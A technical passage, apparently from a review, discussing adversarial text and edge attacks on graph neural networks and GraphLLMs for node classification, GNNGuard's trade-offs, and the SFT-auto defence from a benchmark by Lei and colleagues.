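If an attacker rewrites the abstract of a paper with three genuine citations, a GCN averages four embeddings, three of which are intact. GNNGuard drops the genuine links because the new abstract does not resemble the three neighbours, which leaves only the false text. If the attacker instead adds links to unrelated papers, the same filter helps by removing them.

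The trade-off also depends on the data. Models that rely mainly on text lost little accuracy under edge changes on PubMed, where the text alone is very informative, but much more on product networks, where neighbours matter for classification. When Lei and colleagues rewrote 80% of the training texts before training, SFT-neighbor's accuracy on Citeseer fell by 25%, compared with 5% to 10% for most GNNs.

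The text attack is an extreme case of the label problem. GPT-4o-mini is instructed not to write anything that belongs to the node's original class, but the benchmark still counts only that class as correct. A model that reads the new text correctly and follows it is therefore marked wrong. High accuracy under this attack shows that a model can classify a node without relying on its text, which is useful if the text is forged but not if the document has really changed.

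### SFT-auto

Lei and colleagues first tried training GraphLLMs with random noise added to 10% of the data. Noise on edges helped against edge changes and noise on text helped against text changes, but mixing the two did not protect a model against both. They excluded two versions of GraphGPT trained on noisy text from the comparison because their clean performance was poor. This is the benchmark's most direct sign that robust training can lower clean accuracy in a GraphLLM, though the noise was random, not adversarial.

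Their own defence, SFT-auto, fine-tunes one language model on three kinds of example:

1. Normal examples keep the node's own text and its neighbours.
2. Attack examples replace the node's text with text from a node of another class, and the correct answer is "text_attacked".
3. Recovery examples remove the node's text, so that the model has to classify the node from its neighbours.

At test time, SFT-auto first checks whether a node's text looks attacked. If so, it classifies the node from its neighbours alone. Otherwise, it checks the edges with a fixed rule: if the node's text embedding has a cosine similarity below 0.5 with more than half of its neighbours, it treats the edges as attacked and removes the dissimilar neighbours before classifying the node.

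This is quite different from min-max training with PGD because the false texts do not depend on the model's current loss, so the training never searches for the worst case. It includes no altered edges, and protection against structural attacks comes from the similarity rule. PGD training would also keep the original class as the label for a node whose text now belongs to another class, whereas SFT-auto learns to report the mismatch. This should avoid teaching the wrong associations that Li and colleagues warned about, and it makes the method more like their edge detectors than like adversarial training.

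Lei and colleagues report that SFT-auto performs more evenly against the two kinds of attack than the other models. In discussing the results, they address accuracy under attack but draw no conclusion about clean accuracy. Any loss of clean accuracy would come mainly from false alarms. If SFT-auto wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered nodes, and its accuracy on those nodes fell by 20 points without their text, overall clean accuracy would fall by one point. The edge rule is more likely to misfire on graphs whose links often join dissimilar nodes, because a genuine neighbourhood in such a graph can look like an attacked one.
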